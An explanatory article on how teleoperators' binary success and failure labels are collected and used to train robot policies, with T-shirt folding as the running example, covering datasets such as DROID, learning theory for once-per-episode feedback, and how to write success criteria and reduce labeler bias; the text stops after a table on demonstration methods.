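# Success and failure labels from teleoperators as a training signal for robots

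## How robots learn from demonstrations, and where the success label comes in

A success label is a person's yes-or-no judgment of whether a robot succeeded at a task in one recorded attempt. Robotics groups collect thousands of these labels, often from the workers who control the robots remotely. The labels help the groups choose which recordings a robot should copy and which of its own attempts it should repeat. This is part of robot learning, in which engineers train a model on recorded behaviour because programming each movement by hand is too hard.

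Folding a T-shirt is a common test in the field. A folded shirt is easy to recognise, but it is very hard to write down the movements that will flatten any given crumpled one. In *WARP-RM* (2026), a robot with two arms has to take a crumpled shirt out of a bin and spread it flat on the table. It then has to tuck in the sleeves, fold the shirt in half twice and slide it towards the top-left corner of the table.

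### Recording a fold and copying it

To show a robot how to do a task, a person called a *teleoperator* usually controls its arms remotely while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the commands sent to them. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes six kinds of equipment for this. In a leader-follower system, the teleoperator moves a pair of input arms and the robot's arms follow. Other systems use virtual-reality controllers or cameras that track the person's hands. An *episode* is one recorded attempt, from the reset of the scene to the stop. A *demonstration* is an episode in which a teleoperator controls the robot.

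Demonstrations are expensive because each one ties up a real robot and a person, who often cannot feel what the grippers are touching (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings is useful for training, so somebody has to sort them.

The model that learns from the recordings is called a *policy*, and it turns the robot's observations into actions. The simplest way to train one is *behaviour cloning*. The training program gives the model the images and joint positions from one moment of a demonstration and has it predict the next movements. The program compares the prediction with what the teleoperator did and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. Each episode supplies many such moments. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) lists 800 episodes for garment folding, which yield about 1.1 million training samples of 50 consecutive steps each.

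Behaviour cloning always compares the robot's motion with the teleoperator's. It doesn't account for whether the shirt ended up folded, so it will reproduce a botched fold as readily as a good one.

Many current policies are *vision-language-action models*, large models that take images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Their builders usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text, then train it further on robot data. One example is π0.6, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a vision-language model of 4 billion parameters joined to a part with 860 million more, which produces joint and gripper commands at 50 per second. Because one such policy can attempt many tasks, whether an episode succeeds depends on its instruction. In *ViVa* (2026), the robot must return a folded shirt to its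 basket, so an episode that ends with the shirt neatly folded on the table is a failure.

### Why copying is not enough

A policy trained only by behaviour cloning tends to work some of the time. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a blog post that accompanies the paper, describes getting a robot to succeed in about half of its attempts as easy, and getting from there to success in every attempt as very hard. This is because errors compound. Every model makes small mistakes, and in a physical scene a mistake changes what the robot faces next. The new situation is a little unlike anything in the demonstrations, so the next mistake is more likely and bigger.

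*Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) reports policies trained on 545 successful demonstrations, totaling 5.70 hours, of tasks that included folding clothes. In the failed folding attempts, the gripper often closed beside the fabric or caught the wrong edge. Other attempts failed because the robot kept repeating a movement after the shirt had already reached the intended state. Skilled teleoperators seldom get into these situations, so the recordings show little about how to recover from them.

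The obvious remedy is to let the policy practise and then train it on its own *rollouts*, the episodes in which it controls the robot. Behaviour cloning on raw rollouts would teach the policy to repeat its mistakes, as Physical Intelligence notes, so the attempts worth repeating have to be separated from the rest. The simplest way is to have a person look at the table and mark whether the shirt is folded.

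### Three places where the label enters

The *outcome label* marks a whole episode once, as a success or a failure. The *labeler* who gives it may be the teleoperator, a supervisor or someone reviewing the video later. The labeler follows a written rule, the *success criterion*, which for folding nearly always includes a time limit. The limit is 120 seconds in *Meituan-Robotics-0*, 200 for T-shirts and shorts in Amin and colleagues' work, 240 in *WARP-RM* and 300 in *ViVa*. A tidy fold that took 220 seconds would be a failure in the first two projects but could be a success in the others.

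**Selecting demonstrations.** Teleoperators sometimes fail too, for example by dropping a shirt or running out of time. Behaviour cloning would copy these failures, so the usual practice is to discard the failed demonstrations and train on the rest. The label often doesn't appear in the finished dataset, because every episode in it is a success. In *Rollout then Recycle*, for example, Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) call their demonstrations "successful by construction".

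Some direct evidence suggests that filtering out failed episodes helps. In *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026), adding 8,000 failed episodes to the training data for a block-pushing task lowered the success rate of behaviour cloning from 15.1 to 13.6 percent. The drop is in the expected direction but small, and those failures came from random noise added to the actions, so they differ from a teleoperator's failures.

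The success label matters more for rollouts, in which the robot follows its own policy, than for demonstrations, because no expert chose the actions and there is no other evidence that they were good. Amin and colleagues improved their policy for T-shirts and shorts over two rounds of practice, with 300 rollouts on four robots in each round. No one corrected the robots during these rollouts, so the only human judgement of each attempt was whether it succeeded.

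A training team can use labelled rollouts in several ways. It can *filter* them, keeping only the successes and training the policy to imitate them like demonstrations. It can *condition* the policy, training on every episode with its quality as an extra input, then setting that input to high quality when the robot is deployed. Or it can turn the label into a *reward*, a number the policy is trained to maximize, such as one at the end of an episode that produced a folded shirt and zero otherwise.

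At 50 commands a second, a 100-second fold contains 5,000 commands, but they all share one label, given at the end. A fold that collapses at second 90 may have failed because the robot pinched the wrong edge at second 20. Working out which actions caused the outcome is called *credit assignment*. It is usually done with a *value function*, a model that predicts how well an episode will end from the current situation. Physical Intelligence compares this to judging a chess position by the chance of winning from there. The model learns from many labelled episodes. Suppose eight in ten attempts succeeded once the shirt lay flat, but only four in ten after a sleeve had slipped out of the gripper. The prediction should then fall when the sleeve slips, long before anyone labels the episode. The *advantage* of an action is how much better or worse it made the predicted outcome than expected. Letting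 go of the sleeve has a negative advantage, even in an episode that ends well. RECAP, the training method of Amin and colleagues, gives the policy a two-valued version of the advantage as an input.

Some episodes combine autonomous rollout with human control. For example, a policy folds a garment while a teleoperator watches. When a sleeve gets stuck, the teleoperator takes over, frees it and hands control back. The period of teleoperator control is called an *intervention*. Teams use a lot of them. *Meituan-Robotics-0* uses 400 correction episodes and 400 demonstrations for garment folding. For box assembly, Amin and colleagues collected 360 trials with interventions and 600 autonomous trials in every round.

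The outcome label is hardest to interpret when a person takes over from the policy during an episode. If the shirt ends up folded, the episode counts as a success, but the policy might well have failed if left alone, and the success is partly the person's. Unless the recording also shows who was in control at each moment, a training program cannot distinguish a rescued episode from one that needed no help.

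### How 50 people labelled DROID

The best-known example of the practice is *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), a large public dataset of a single-armed robot handling everyday objects in homes, offices and laboratories. Fifty data collectors at 13 institutions recorded it over 12 months. At each new scene, a collector typed in or selected the tasks that were possible there. The software then picked one at random for each episode, so that collectors would not drift towards the easy ones. The collector used virtual-reality hand controllers to guide the robot through the task, and marked whether the attempt had succeeded. A typical session ran to as many as 100 episodes, or about 20 minutes of recorded interaction, before the robot moved to another scene.

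The person who had just done the task also judged whether it succeeded. Khazatsky and colleagues describe no written success criterion for these episodes and no second labeler. But they had crowd workers word the instructions, collecting up to three independent versions per episode.

The collectors marked about 76,000 episodes as successes and roughly 16,000, or about one in six, as "not successful". The public release includes the failures, but the dataset's stated size excludes them, and Khazatsky and colleagues left them out when they trained their own policies. They report that their training mixture worked well. In their experiments, they varied the source of the additional data and the number of different scenes it covered, but did not test training with the failures included.

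That was the practice in 2024, and for a dataset meant for imitation it was a sensible one. Attitudes to the discarded part have changed since. At the end of the same year, the inspectors behind *RoboMIND* (2024) still removed failed demonstrations from the main data, but they sorted and documented them for research on failure detection and rewards. A year later, *Ctrl-World* (2025) used the whole of DROID, failures included, to train a *world model*, which predicts what the cameras will show after a given action. A model like that has to predict bad grasps as well as good ones, so the failures are useful to it in a way they are not to behaviour cloning. (*Ctrl-World* counts about 19,000 failures in DROID, some 3,000 more than the original paper, so a failure rate quoted for the dataset depends on whose count it uses.)

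How much this helps is less certain. In the block-pushing experiment, the 8,000 failures that hurt behaviour cloning were also used to train a world model, and a policy trained inside that model improved from 17.3 to 18.5 percent on average. That gain is smaller than the reported spread of about two points.

The need for failures is even clearer for models that score episodes, which can't learn to tell good folds from bad ones by seeing only good ones. *DenseReward* (2026) draws 1,500 successes and 1,486 failures from DROID, a nearly even split that one would not expect from the dataset's official size. NVIDIA now distributes a copy of DROID with successes and failures in separate folders, both meant for research use. Some groups collect failures on purpose. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) presents a mostly teleoperated collection of 4,545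 failed and 657 successful episodes, and the RobIn Lab at the University of Texas has helped open a crowdsourced collection of robot failures called Oopsie Data.

In November 2026, Ye and colleagues found that most robot datasets were still strongly biased towards successful demonstrations, with failures frequently thrown away or only coarsely labelled. Groups that keep both successes and failures now use the outcome label to decide which model to train on an episode, rather than whether to train on it at all.

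### Three other signals that people give

Outcome labels are easy to confuse with other kinds of human feedback, which often come from the same people during the same shift. A *correction* is the actions a teleoperator takes during an intervention, which show what the robot should have done. A *preference* is a judgement about which of two episodes was the better attempt at the task. A *graded score* rates a single episode on a scale, such as one to five or the share of the task completed.

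Suppose one attempt at the T-shirt ends with a crooked sleeve and another ends in a heap. Under a strict criterion, both get the same outcome label, failure. A preference would rank the crooked sleeve above the heap but would not show whether either was good enough. Graded scores might be four for the sleeve and one for the heap. A correction would show how to straighten the sleeve, if a teleoperator noticed in time. Amin and colleagues add that taking over disrupts the episode and does little to improve finer qualities such as speed.

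Success and failure labels can also be converted into preferences between episodes. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) got many of the preferences for their reward model without asking anyone, by pairing a successful demonstration with a failed episode of the same task and preferring the success. The reverse does not work, because the better of two episodes may still be a failure.

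## Deciding whether a yes-or-no label can express the goal

An outcome label has two possible values, so it can carry at most one bit of information, and it usually carries less. If a policy folds the shirt nine times in ten, anyone would guess "success" before looking at the table, and a label that confirms the guess adds little. Information theory measures this with *binary entropy*, the average information in a yes-or-no result that comes out "yes" with probability p:

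H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p)

A label carries at most one bit of information, when p = 0.5, and the amount falls to zero as the result becomes certain. The labels from one of Amin and colleagues' rounds of 300 rollouts would carry at most 300 bits at a success rate of 50 percent, about 141 at 90 percent, and about 58 at 97 percent. About 46 of those 58 bits would come from nine failures, so as a policy improves, its further training depends more on a few failed episodes.

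If every demonstration in a set is a success, p = 1 and the labels carry no information. A policy can still learn a great deal from such a set, but only from the recorded movements. The success and failure labels in DROID hold at most about 61,000 bits in total, less than 8 kilobytes. Training on the successes alone uses that information only to select the episodes, and the labels give the policy no further signal.

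These figures are upper limits for someone who knows the success rate but hasn't seen the episode. Someone who has watched the robot leave the shirt in a heap already knows the label will be "failure", on any sensible idea of "folded". That label helps a training program learn which behaviour failed, but it doesn't show exactly what the labeler wants. A label can show that only if people with different goals would label the episode differently.

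### Different goals, same labels

Suppose a training team sees only the labels on a set of folding episodes and has to infer which of three goals the labeler had. The labeler may want the robot to fold the shirt, to fold it with the collar facing up, or to fold it without knocking anything over. The table gives the label each goal would produce.

| Episode | Folded | Folded, collar up | Folded, nothing knocked over |
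| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Neat fold, collar up, table undisturbed | success | success | success |
| 2. Shirt left in a heap, table undisturbed | failure | failure | failure |
| 3. Neat fold, collar down, table undisturbed | success | failure | success |
| 4. Neat fold, collar up, cup knocked over | success | success | failure |

Episodes 1 and 2 fit all three goals equally well, and so would ten thousand more like them. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. Episode 3 separates the collar goal from the other two, and episode 4 does this for the cup goal. If the labeler marks episodes 3 and 4 as successes, only the plain goal fits. If the labeler marks both as failures, none of the three is right, and the labeler probably wants the collar up and the cup left standing.

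If the labeler may or may not care about each of ten such requirements, there are 1,024 possible goals. Ten labels are enough to identify the right one if each comes from an episode that violates a different requirement and meets all the others. A round of 300 rollouts provides far more labels than that, but nothing ensures that it includes those ten episodes. Skilled teleoperators working at a cleared table would never produce episode 4, and if they were trained to keep the collar up, they would never produce episode 3 either. A team can stage the missing episodes, which takes a few minutes for a collar or a cup, but the harder part is thinking of the requirement beforehand.

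The time limits in the previous section work the same way. If every successful fold in a dataset took less than 100 seconds, the labels are equally consistent with a 120-second limit and a 300-second limit.

How much this matters depends on the training method. A policy trained by behaviour cloning on collar-up folds will mostly keep folding with the collar up, even though the labels don't specify the collar's position. A policy trained to maximize success may not, because it could find a quicker fold that leaves the collar underneath. A labeler who cares about the collar will mark that fold as a failure, so the new labels will reflect the goal. But if the team keeps training on old labels, or on the predictions of a model trained on them, the policy gets no signal that the collar matters.

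### What theory guarantees from one label per episode

Even when the label captures the goal, it isn't obvious that a robot can learn from one bit at the end of each attempt. Most of the theory of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and reward, assumes a reward after every step. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that gets a single yes or no per attempt, with clothes folding as one of its motivating examples.

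They have to assume some link between what the robot does and what the labeler says. In their model, a known function turns the whole episode τ into a list of numbers φ(τ), its *features*. The labeler has a fixed list of weights w, which the learner doesn't know. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, and the score sets the chance of a success label:

P(success | τ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·φ(τ)))

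A score of zero gives an even chance of success, a score of 2 gives 88 percent and a score of −2 gives 12 percent. After every episode, the learner re-estimates the weights from all the labels so far and updates its counts of where each action has led. It then picks the policy with the best predicted chance of success, after adding a bonus for anything it has seldom tried so that it explores.

Chatterji and colleagues measure performance by *regret*. If the best possible policy would succeed 95 percent of the time and the learner's policy succeeds 60 percent of the time, that episode adds 0.35 to the regret. They proved that, with high probability, total regret over N episodes grows no faster than the square root of N, apart from logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore roughly halves the bound on average regret per episode. Picking the best policy may take an impractical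 amount of computation, because the right action can depend on everything that has happened in the episode. Under further assumptions, they give a computationally efficient version, but its regret bound grows faster, as N to the power of two thirds.

The theorem shows that learning is possible, but it doesn't help with planning data collection. For a toy task with 100 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, the bound exceeds the number of episodes, N, until N reaches about 480 million, so below that it doesn't rule out failure in every episode. This calculation sets the bound's hidden constants to one and omits the terms for learning the labeler's weights, which would raise the bound further. Real learners do far better than such worst-case bounds, mostly because they don't start from scratch.

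*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss from giving a learner one score at the end of each episode, instead of a reward at every step, can be modest. If the situations that different policies reach overlap enough, the learner with one score needs about H times as many episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode. But the paper also constructs a two-step task with d features in which that learner needs a number of episodes exponential in d, while a learner with a reward at each step needs about d². A learner that first fits a reward model to the outcomes and only then looks for a good policy can also get stuck, because it may never visit the situations that would expose the model's mistakes.

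Robot teams often train on a fixed set of recordings. Ren and Xie (2026) study this case in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They first assume that the label equals, on average, the sum of hidden rewards for the individual steps. Having only one label per episode then again multiplies the number of episodes needed by a factor of H, so a task with 50 decisions would need roughly 50 times as many.

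A shirt fold doesn't fit that description well, since a perfect first half does not make up for a botched second half. It is closer to what Ren and Xie call an all-success objective, in which an episode counts only if every stage goes right. They proved that the number of episodes needed to learn from such labels can grow as 2^H, where H is the number of stages. In the hard case, each stage has two options, only one of which is right, and the recordings choose between them at random. Only one episode in 2^H then succeeds, and a failure gives almost no information about which stage went wrong. The shirt task in *WARP-RM* has about six stages, so about one random episode in 64 would succeed. With 20 stages, it would be about one in a million.

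Demonstrations make the method workable in practice. A teleoperator who gets each of six stages right nine times in ten will succeed in 53 percent of episodes, close to the 50 percent rate at which a label carries the most information. The exponential result matters most for long tasks that nobody can yet do reliably, and less for a policy that already works about half the time.

Ren and Xie also measure how much an episode's outcome leaves undetermined about the reward at each step. Their coefficient compares how much two accounts of the per-step rewards differ with how much the resulting outcomes differ. When it is large, two very different accounts of what went right at each step produce nearly the same labels.

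One remedy is to ask for more labels per episode. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided each episode into m equal segments and gave the learner a yes-or-no label for each. They proved that no algorithm can beat a lower bound on regret containing the factor e^(H·r/2m), where H is the number of steps per episode and r is the largest possible reward per step. If H·r is 10, the part of the bound that depends on m falls from about 148 with one label per episode to about 6 with five. If the learner instead gets a noisy total score for each segment, using more segments hardly helps.

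The difference arises because the curve that turns a score into the chance of a yes flattens far from zero. Over a long segment, the score can move so far from zero that the label is almost certain. A slightly better fold then barely changes the chance of a yes, though the improvement still shows up in a numerical total.

Real labelers break the assumptions behind these guarantees. In the model of Chatterji and colleagues, the same episode always has the same chance of being labeled a success, whoever labels it and however tired they are, and the learner knows every feature that the label depends on. If the labeler cares about the collar and the features don't include it, no set of weights will reproduce the labels, and more data won't help. The learner must also be free to try actions just because they are unfamiliar, which on a real robot may tear shirts and break cups.

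Chatterji and colleagues define the value of a policy as its chance of earning a success label, so their theorem guarantees progress only towards earning that label. A policy that folds the shirt but also sweeps a cup off the table has zero regret if the labeler looks only at the shirt.

### The label as a choice between options

Another line of theory models how a person chooses what feedback to give. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some behaviour of the robot. They assume that the person has a *reward function* in mind, a score for every possible behaviour, and tends to choose the option whose behaviour scores highest. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × its score), where β measures how reliably the person picks the highest-scoring option.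 The robot can then use Bayes' rule to give more weight to the reward functions that would have made the person's choice likely.

The scheme can be used to compare an outcome label with a preference and a correction. The last column of the table assumes a person who always picks the best option.

| Feedback | Options the person chooses from | What the choice implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome label | Success or failure | Success: the episode is at least as good as the one the person expected. Failure: the expected one is at least as good |
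| Preference | The two episodes on show | The chosen episode is at least as good as the other |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the arm | The corrected motion is at least as good as the motion after any other push |

In Jeon and colleagues' scheme, the closest thing to a success label is reward and punishment, a plus or a minus for what the robot did. They don't treat the plus or minus as the reward itself, because people in earlier experiments rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. So a label, like a preference, compares two episodes, the one the robot performed and the one the labeler expected.

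If r is the score of the actual episode and c is the score of the expected one, the chance of a success label is e^(βr) / (e^(βr) + e^(βc)), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r−c))). As long as c is constant, this is the same curve that Chatterji and colleagues assume in the theory of once-per-episode feedback. But c may well change when people do the labeling. With β = 1, a fold that scores 2 points above what the labeler expects earns a success label 88 percent of the time. If the labeler gets used to better folds over the following weeks and c rises by 2, an identical fold earns one only half the time. One of the main purposes of a written success criterion is to keep c constant.

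A preference and a label each carry at most one bit, but preferences stay more informative as the policy improves. When a policy succeeds 97 percent of the time, each label carries about 0.19 bits. The team can still ask the labeler to compare two good folds of similar quality, and the answer may carry nearly a full bit.

A correction can carry more, because the person has more options. Choosing one push out of 1,000 clearly different ones could convey up to about 10 bits. (A teleoperator's intervention goes further than the single push that Jeon and colleagues model. It replaces the robot's motion for several seconds, which makes it more like a short demonstration.)

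More bits do not always mean more information about the goal. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a small grid towards a target and may or may not walk over a rug. A correction that pushes the robot's path off the rug shows that the rug matters. It gives no information about the target, because every path the person could have produced by pushing ends there. Similarly, when a teleoperator frees a stuck sleeve, the robot learns how to free sleeves but not whether the finished shirt needs its collar up. An outcome label, by contrast, records whether the result was a success but doesn't specify how to reach it.

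That suggests using several kinds of feedback. In theory, the best kind to request at any point is the one expected to reduce the robot's uncertainty most, taking into account the human time it requires. When Jeon and colleagues tried this rule in simulation, demonstrations were the best choice early on, when the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

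They also point out that the choice of feedback is informative. A teleoperator watching a rollout can take over at any moment, so if the episode fails without an intervention, the robot could infer something from the teleoperator's decision not to step in. It would have to allow for the chance that the teleoperator was looking elsewhere.

### What the coarse label has going for it

Despite these limits, outcome labels have advantages, and the first is that they take little effort to collect. Somebody who can see the table presses a button once. A preference needs a second episode to compare with, and a correction needs a skilled person who watches throughout and has the controls at hand.

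The label also doesn't require anyone to specify how to fold. Chatterji and colleagues, and later Liu and colleagues, observe that it is much easier to check whether clothes are folded than to score each action. To give rewards during the fold, someone would have to decide how much a flat sleeve at second 30 is worth compared with a straight hem at second 60. If they set the sleeve reward too high, the policy may learn to keep flattening sleeves.

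The few bits in a success or failure label can be enough to improve a policy that is already fairly good. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay about language models, notes that reinforcement learning often gives a model one success or failure label after hundreds of thousands of words or word fragments, yet it can take the model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within a few hundred to a few thousand training steps. The essay argues that imitation supplies many more bits, but most concern details that don't affect success, while the few bits in an outcome label are all relevant to the task. Those few bits are enough if the model needs only a small change, but far too few to teach it from scratch.

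The argument carries over to robots fairly well. A demonstration records in detail how one teleoperator happened to move, and much of that detail doesn't affect whether the shirt ends up folded. A vision-language-action model trained on demonstrations also starts with a reasonable chance of success, which the argument requires. But the essay assumes, in a footnote, that the reward is perfectly specified. That assumption is doubtful for a robot whose labels never covered the collar or the cup.

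Prior knowledge can also let a robot learn more from each label. In *ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022), 12 people steered a simulated robot arm by looking at a screen, in tasks such as flipping light switches. The robot wasn't told which switch the person meant, and the only feedback was a button press for success or failure at the end of each episode. But it had already practised flipping switches in many positions. After a success, the program detected which switch had moved, inferred that the person had wanted that one, and worked out what a good policy would have done at each step. It then trained on those actions instead of the ones the robot had taken. It reused failed attempts in the same way, assuming the person had wanted the same switch throughout. The system learned to interpret a person's gaze in under ten minutes of training with that person, and most participants succeeded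 more often than with an interface that did not adapt.

A person could press the button once instead of specifying a switch's position in three dimensions, because the researchers had decided beforehand what kinds of goal they might have. Someone who wanted the switch flipped gently could not have conveyed that with the same button.

The last advantage is that outcome labels don't penalize a policy for departing from the teleoperator's methods. A policy that copies a teleoperator will usually inherit the teleoperator's habits, including the slow ones. With outcome labels, a robot that straightens a shirt with one quick flick earns the same label as one that uses four careful tugs. Chatterji and colleagues prove a guarantee that involves no demonstrator and compares the learner with the best possible policy.

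The label ignores how the shirt came to be flat, so it leaves part of the goal unspecified. This lets a policy switch to the flick, but it also lets the policy knock over a cup on the way. Preferences and corrections can rule out some of these side effects once somebody has seen them happen. Otherwise, the team has to decide in advance which parts of the method it cares about and write them into the success criterion.

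## Defining success and recording the label

A success criterion must specify which end state counts, how long it must last, how neat it must be and how much time the robot gets. The team must also decide who compares each episode with the criterion, when they do it and what they can see. If the team leaves any of these open, each labeler will fill the gap in their own way. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes software that sorts robot recordings for training, and its reviews got worse when the success criterion was vague or wrong.

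### Turning an end state into a rule

Success criteria for folding usually specify where the garment must end up as well as how it should look. Physical Intelligence requires the T-shirt or shorts to be folded and stacked in the top right corner of the table, while *χ0* (2026) requires the folded T-shirt to be in the centre.

The team also has to decide whether a mistake along the way can make an episode a failure even if the robot completes the task. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to testing robot policies, includes a sample report in which a run succeeds if it ends with an energy bar on a wooden tray and the tray on the table. Collisions with other items don't count against the robot. The T-shirt rule in *ALOE* (2026) is stricter about method. An episode fails if the gripper closes on nothing, picks up several layers at once or hits the table, or if the robot keeps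 shaking the shirt or starts folding before the shirt is flat. These labels reflect more of what the team wants, but a robot that misses one grasp and then folds the shirt well gets the same label as one that never folds it.

The hold time matters because a shirt can look folded for half a second while a gripper is still pressing it down. Simulated benchmarks often have this problem because a program checks the scene as the robot works and ends the episode as a success the first time its condition holds. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) uses "phantom success" for credit that the robot didn't earn, for instance because it only passed through the accepted state. Some teams accept such moments on purpose. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), briefly lifting an object counts as success even if the robot then drops it. *FoveaVLA* (2026) is stricter and counts a towel as folded only after the robot lets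 go of it.

A rule can also be too narrow. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* calls an episode a "silent failure" when the robot carries out the instruction but the checker rejects its route or end state. If the instruction is just "fold the shirt" and the rule requires the top right corner, a good fold on the left is a silent failure.

Neatness is harder to define. The towel rule in *FoveaVLA* requires one half-fold with opposite edges aligned, but it doesn't specify how many centimetres out of line the edges can be. Physical Intelligence has its raters judge several aspects of each episode, such as fold quality and placement, and merges the answers into one success label. In one experiment, the collar also had to face up. Storing the separate answers with the merged label takes almost no space and shows which condition an episode failed.

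The time limit can change the success rate more than the neatness rule does. *iFlyBot-VLA Technical Report* (2025) sets a three-minute limit for folding. With no limit, the robot succeeded in nearly 90 percent of attempts, because it could keep searching for the garment's corners and repeat the flattening step until it worked. Most of the failures in Physical Intelligence's box-assembly task also came from running out of time. Many failures in such data are competent attempts that were too slow. Training on those labels pushes a policy to work faster, which may be useful in a factory, but the labels don't show that the folding itself was fine.

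It helps to decide beforehand how to label ambiguous endings. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) tested policies on putting a green ball into a basket within 30 seconds, and specified that a ball still in the gripper when time ran out was a failure.

### A sample criterion for folding a T-shirt

The following example criterion covers all of these choices. The corner and the 200 seconds come from Physical Intelligence's task, and the other numbers are illustrative.

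> The episode is a success if both grippers let go of the T-shirt within 200 seconds of the start signal, and the shirt then lies folded inside the marked square at the top right of the table for five seconds. "Folded" means the shirt forms one rectangle with the collar facing up and nothing sticking out by more than 3 centimetres. The robot may drop the shirt and try again. The episode is a failure if a person touches the shirt or steers the robot, if the shirt tears, or if anything else on the table falls over. The labeler judges from the recorded video and gives no label if the video does not show whether a condition holds.

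This rule is for rollouts. For demonstrations, the team would drop the clause about steering. It settles three cases that labelers might otherwise argue about:

- The grippers release a neat fold at 197 seconds, and it springs open at 200. This is a failure, because the fold did not last five seconds.
- The robot drops the shirt twice, picks it up each time and finishes a neat fold at 180 seconds. This is a success. A team that cares about the drops should count them separately, since, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, a 90 percent success rate with retries is not the same as 90 percent at the first attempt.
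- One sleeve sticks out by 2 centimetres, and the labeler thinks it looks sloppy. This is a success too. If the rest of the team agrees that it looks sloppy, they should change the number and relabel the old episodes. Otherwise the dataset will mix two criteria under one name.

### Who gives the label, and when

The teleoperator is the cheapest labeler because they are already at the controls. They know, for example, which shirt they were supposed to fold and whether they pushed a cup aside on purpose. Someone who sees only the video has to guess unless the recording includes the instruction.

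The teleoperator who labels an episode may want it to count as a success, since a failure may mean doing the task again. A researcher who trained the policy would also like it to do well. In Cowling's study, one operator recorded all 225 demonstrations and later scored 1,340 test episodes live, knowing which policy was running. Cowling then checked the score sheet against the joint and camera recordings. The operator had little room to score generously because a ball is either in the basket or not, but there is more room in a task such as sewing, where someone has to judge whether a hem is straight enough.

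For rollouts, a team can hide from the labeler which policy is running. In *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), the operator runs every policy in random order on one starting layout before setting up the next. The evaluator in the energy-bar example also did not know which policy was running, and had taken no part in collecting data or training the policies. *FailBench* (2026) reports two arrangements that take more work. RoboArena had people at seven institutions make double-blind comparisons between policies over 600 episodes, and ManipulationNet has a central committee verify every performance that teams submit.

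Demonstrations cannot be blinded in this way, because teleoperators know they were controlling the robot. If a team wants a disinterested label for a demonstration, a second person has to give it.

A second person doesn't solve every problem either. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), three scorers wrote the rubric themselves, and each task had a single scorer, which keeps the standard consistent within a task. But if the scorer for folding shorts has an odd idea of a good fold, it will affect every label for that task, and no one will be able to tell from the data. *RoboLineage* had two experts label the same 500 rollouts independently, from raw video and robot logs, before they settled on a consensus. This takes twice the labour, but a second look can change many labels. In *RoboGrade* (2026), the first and final labels for task completion agreed in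 only 73.2 percent of the episodes flagged for review.

Measurements of how much teleoperators overrate their own attempts are hard to find. Robotics papers tend to report their precautions against this bias but not its size, so the case for independent labelling rests mostly on general caution about people grading their own work.

There is even less evidence on pay. *The Operator Quality Problem*, a guide from a robotics vendor, recommends adding a bonus of 5 to 50 cents per accepted demonstration to an hourly wage. It argues that paying only by the hour, or for every recorded episode, gives operators no reason to do the task well. The guide offers no data on whether the bonuses work. They could plausibly improve the demonstrations if someone else decides which to accept, but if teleoperators label their own episodes, the bonus pays them for pressing "success". The sums are small. At 10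 cents each, 60 accepted demonstrations an hour would add $6 to a wage of at least $24, and labeling five doubtful folds as successes would earn an operator 50 cents. The guide also suggests a reviewer bonus based on the team's quality, which would give reviewers a financial stake too.

Teams can label an episode on the spot or later from video. Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) describes training a two-armed robot to fold T-shirts. Teleoperators needed both hands for the input arms, so they started and stopped each recording with foot pedals. The team filmed every test rollout and scored it afterwards, marking it pass or fail and rating the look of each successful fold from one to five. Whoever scores a video can pause it, replay it and apply a new criterion to old episodes. Hugging Face filtered the demonstrations more crudely, discarding any whose final frame did not show a properly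 folded shirt.

Reviewing demonstrations later can also introduce bias. In *Visible Touch* (2026), the team found that it tilted the dataset towards shorter, "less recoverable" demonstrations, probably because reviewers are tempted to discard episodes in which the teleoperator fumbles and then recovers, even though a policy needs examples of such recoveries. The team left success labels out of its acceptance rule and kept 397 of 400 demonstrations, rejecting only three, in which the robot never carried out the motion.

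### What the labeler can see and the robot can't

Someone standing at the table can check the shirt from every side and look under it, but the robot's cameras may show only a neat rectangle from above. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that judging a whole episode requires having "the decisive state in view", but the recording may not show that state.

Other sensors can miss failures too. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026), a study in simulation, a simple rule labels episodes as successful from the robot's joint readings alone. Some of those episodes are failures in which the arms made the right motions but the cube or peg ended up in the wrong place.

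The closest experiment on hidden information is in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot. The robot had to use its nearer hand to pick up and place a block that lay outside its initial field of view. Teleoperators demonstrated the task in three ways, and the team fine-tuned a vision-language-action model on each set of demonstrations. The team then tested each resulting policy in 30 trials.

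| How the teleoperator demonstrated | Correct arm | Block picked and placed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stood in the scene, saw the block directly and reached for it | 50% | 33% |
| Had the robot's view, but already knew where the block was and reached for it | 53% | 40% |
| Had the robot's view, and made the robot lean over and find the block before choosing an arm | 100% | 60% |

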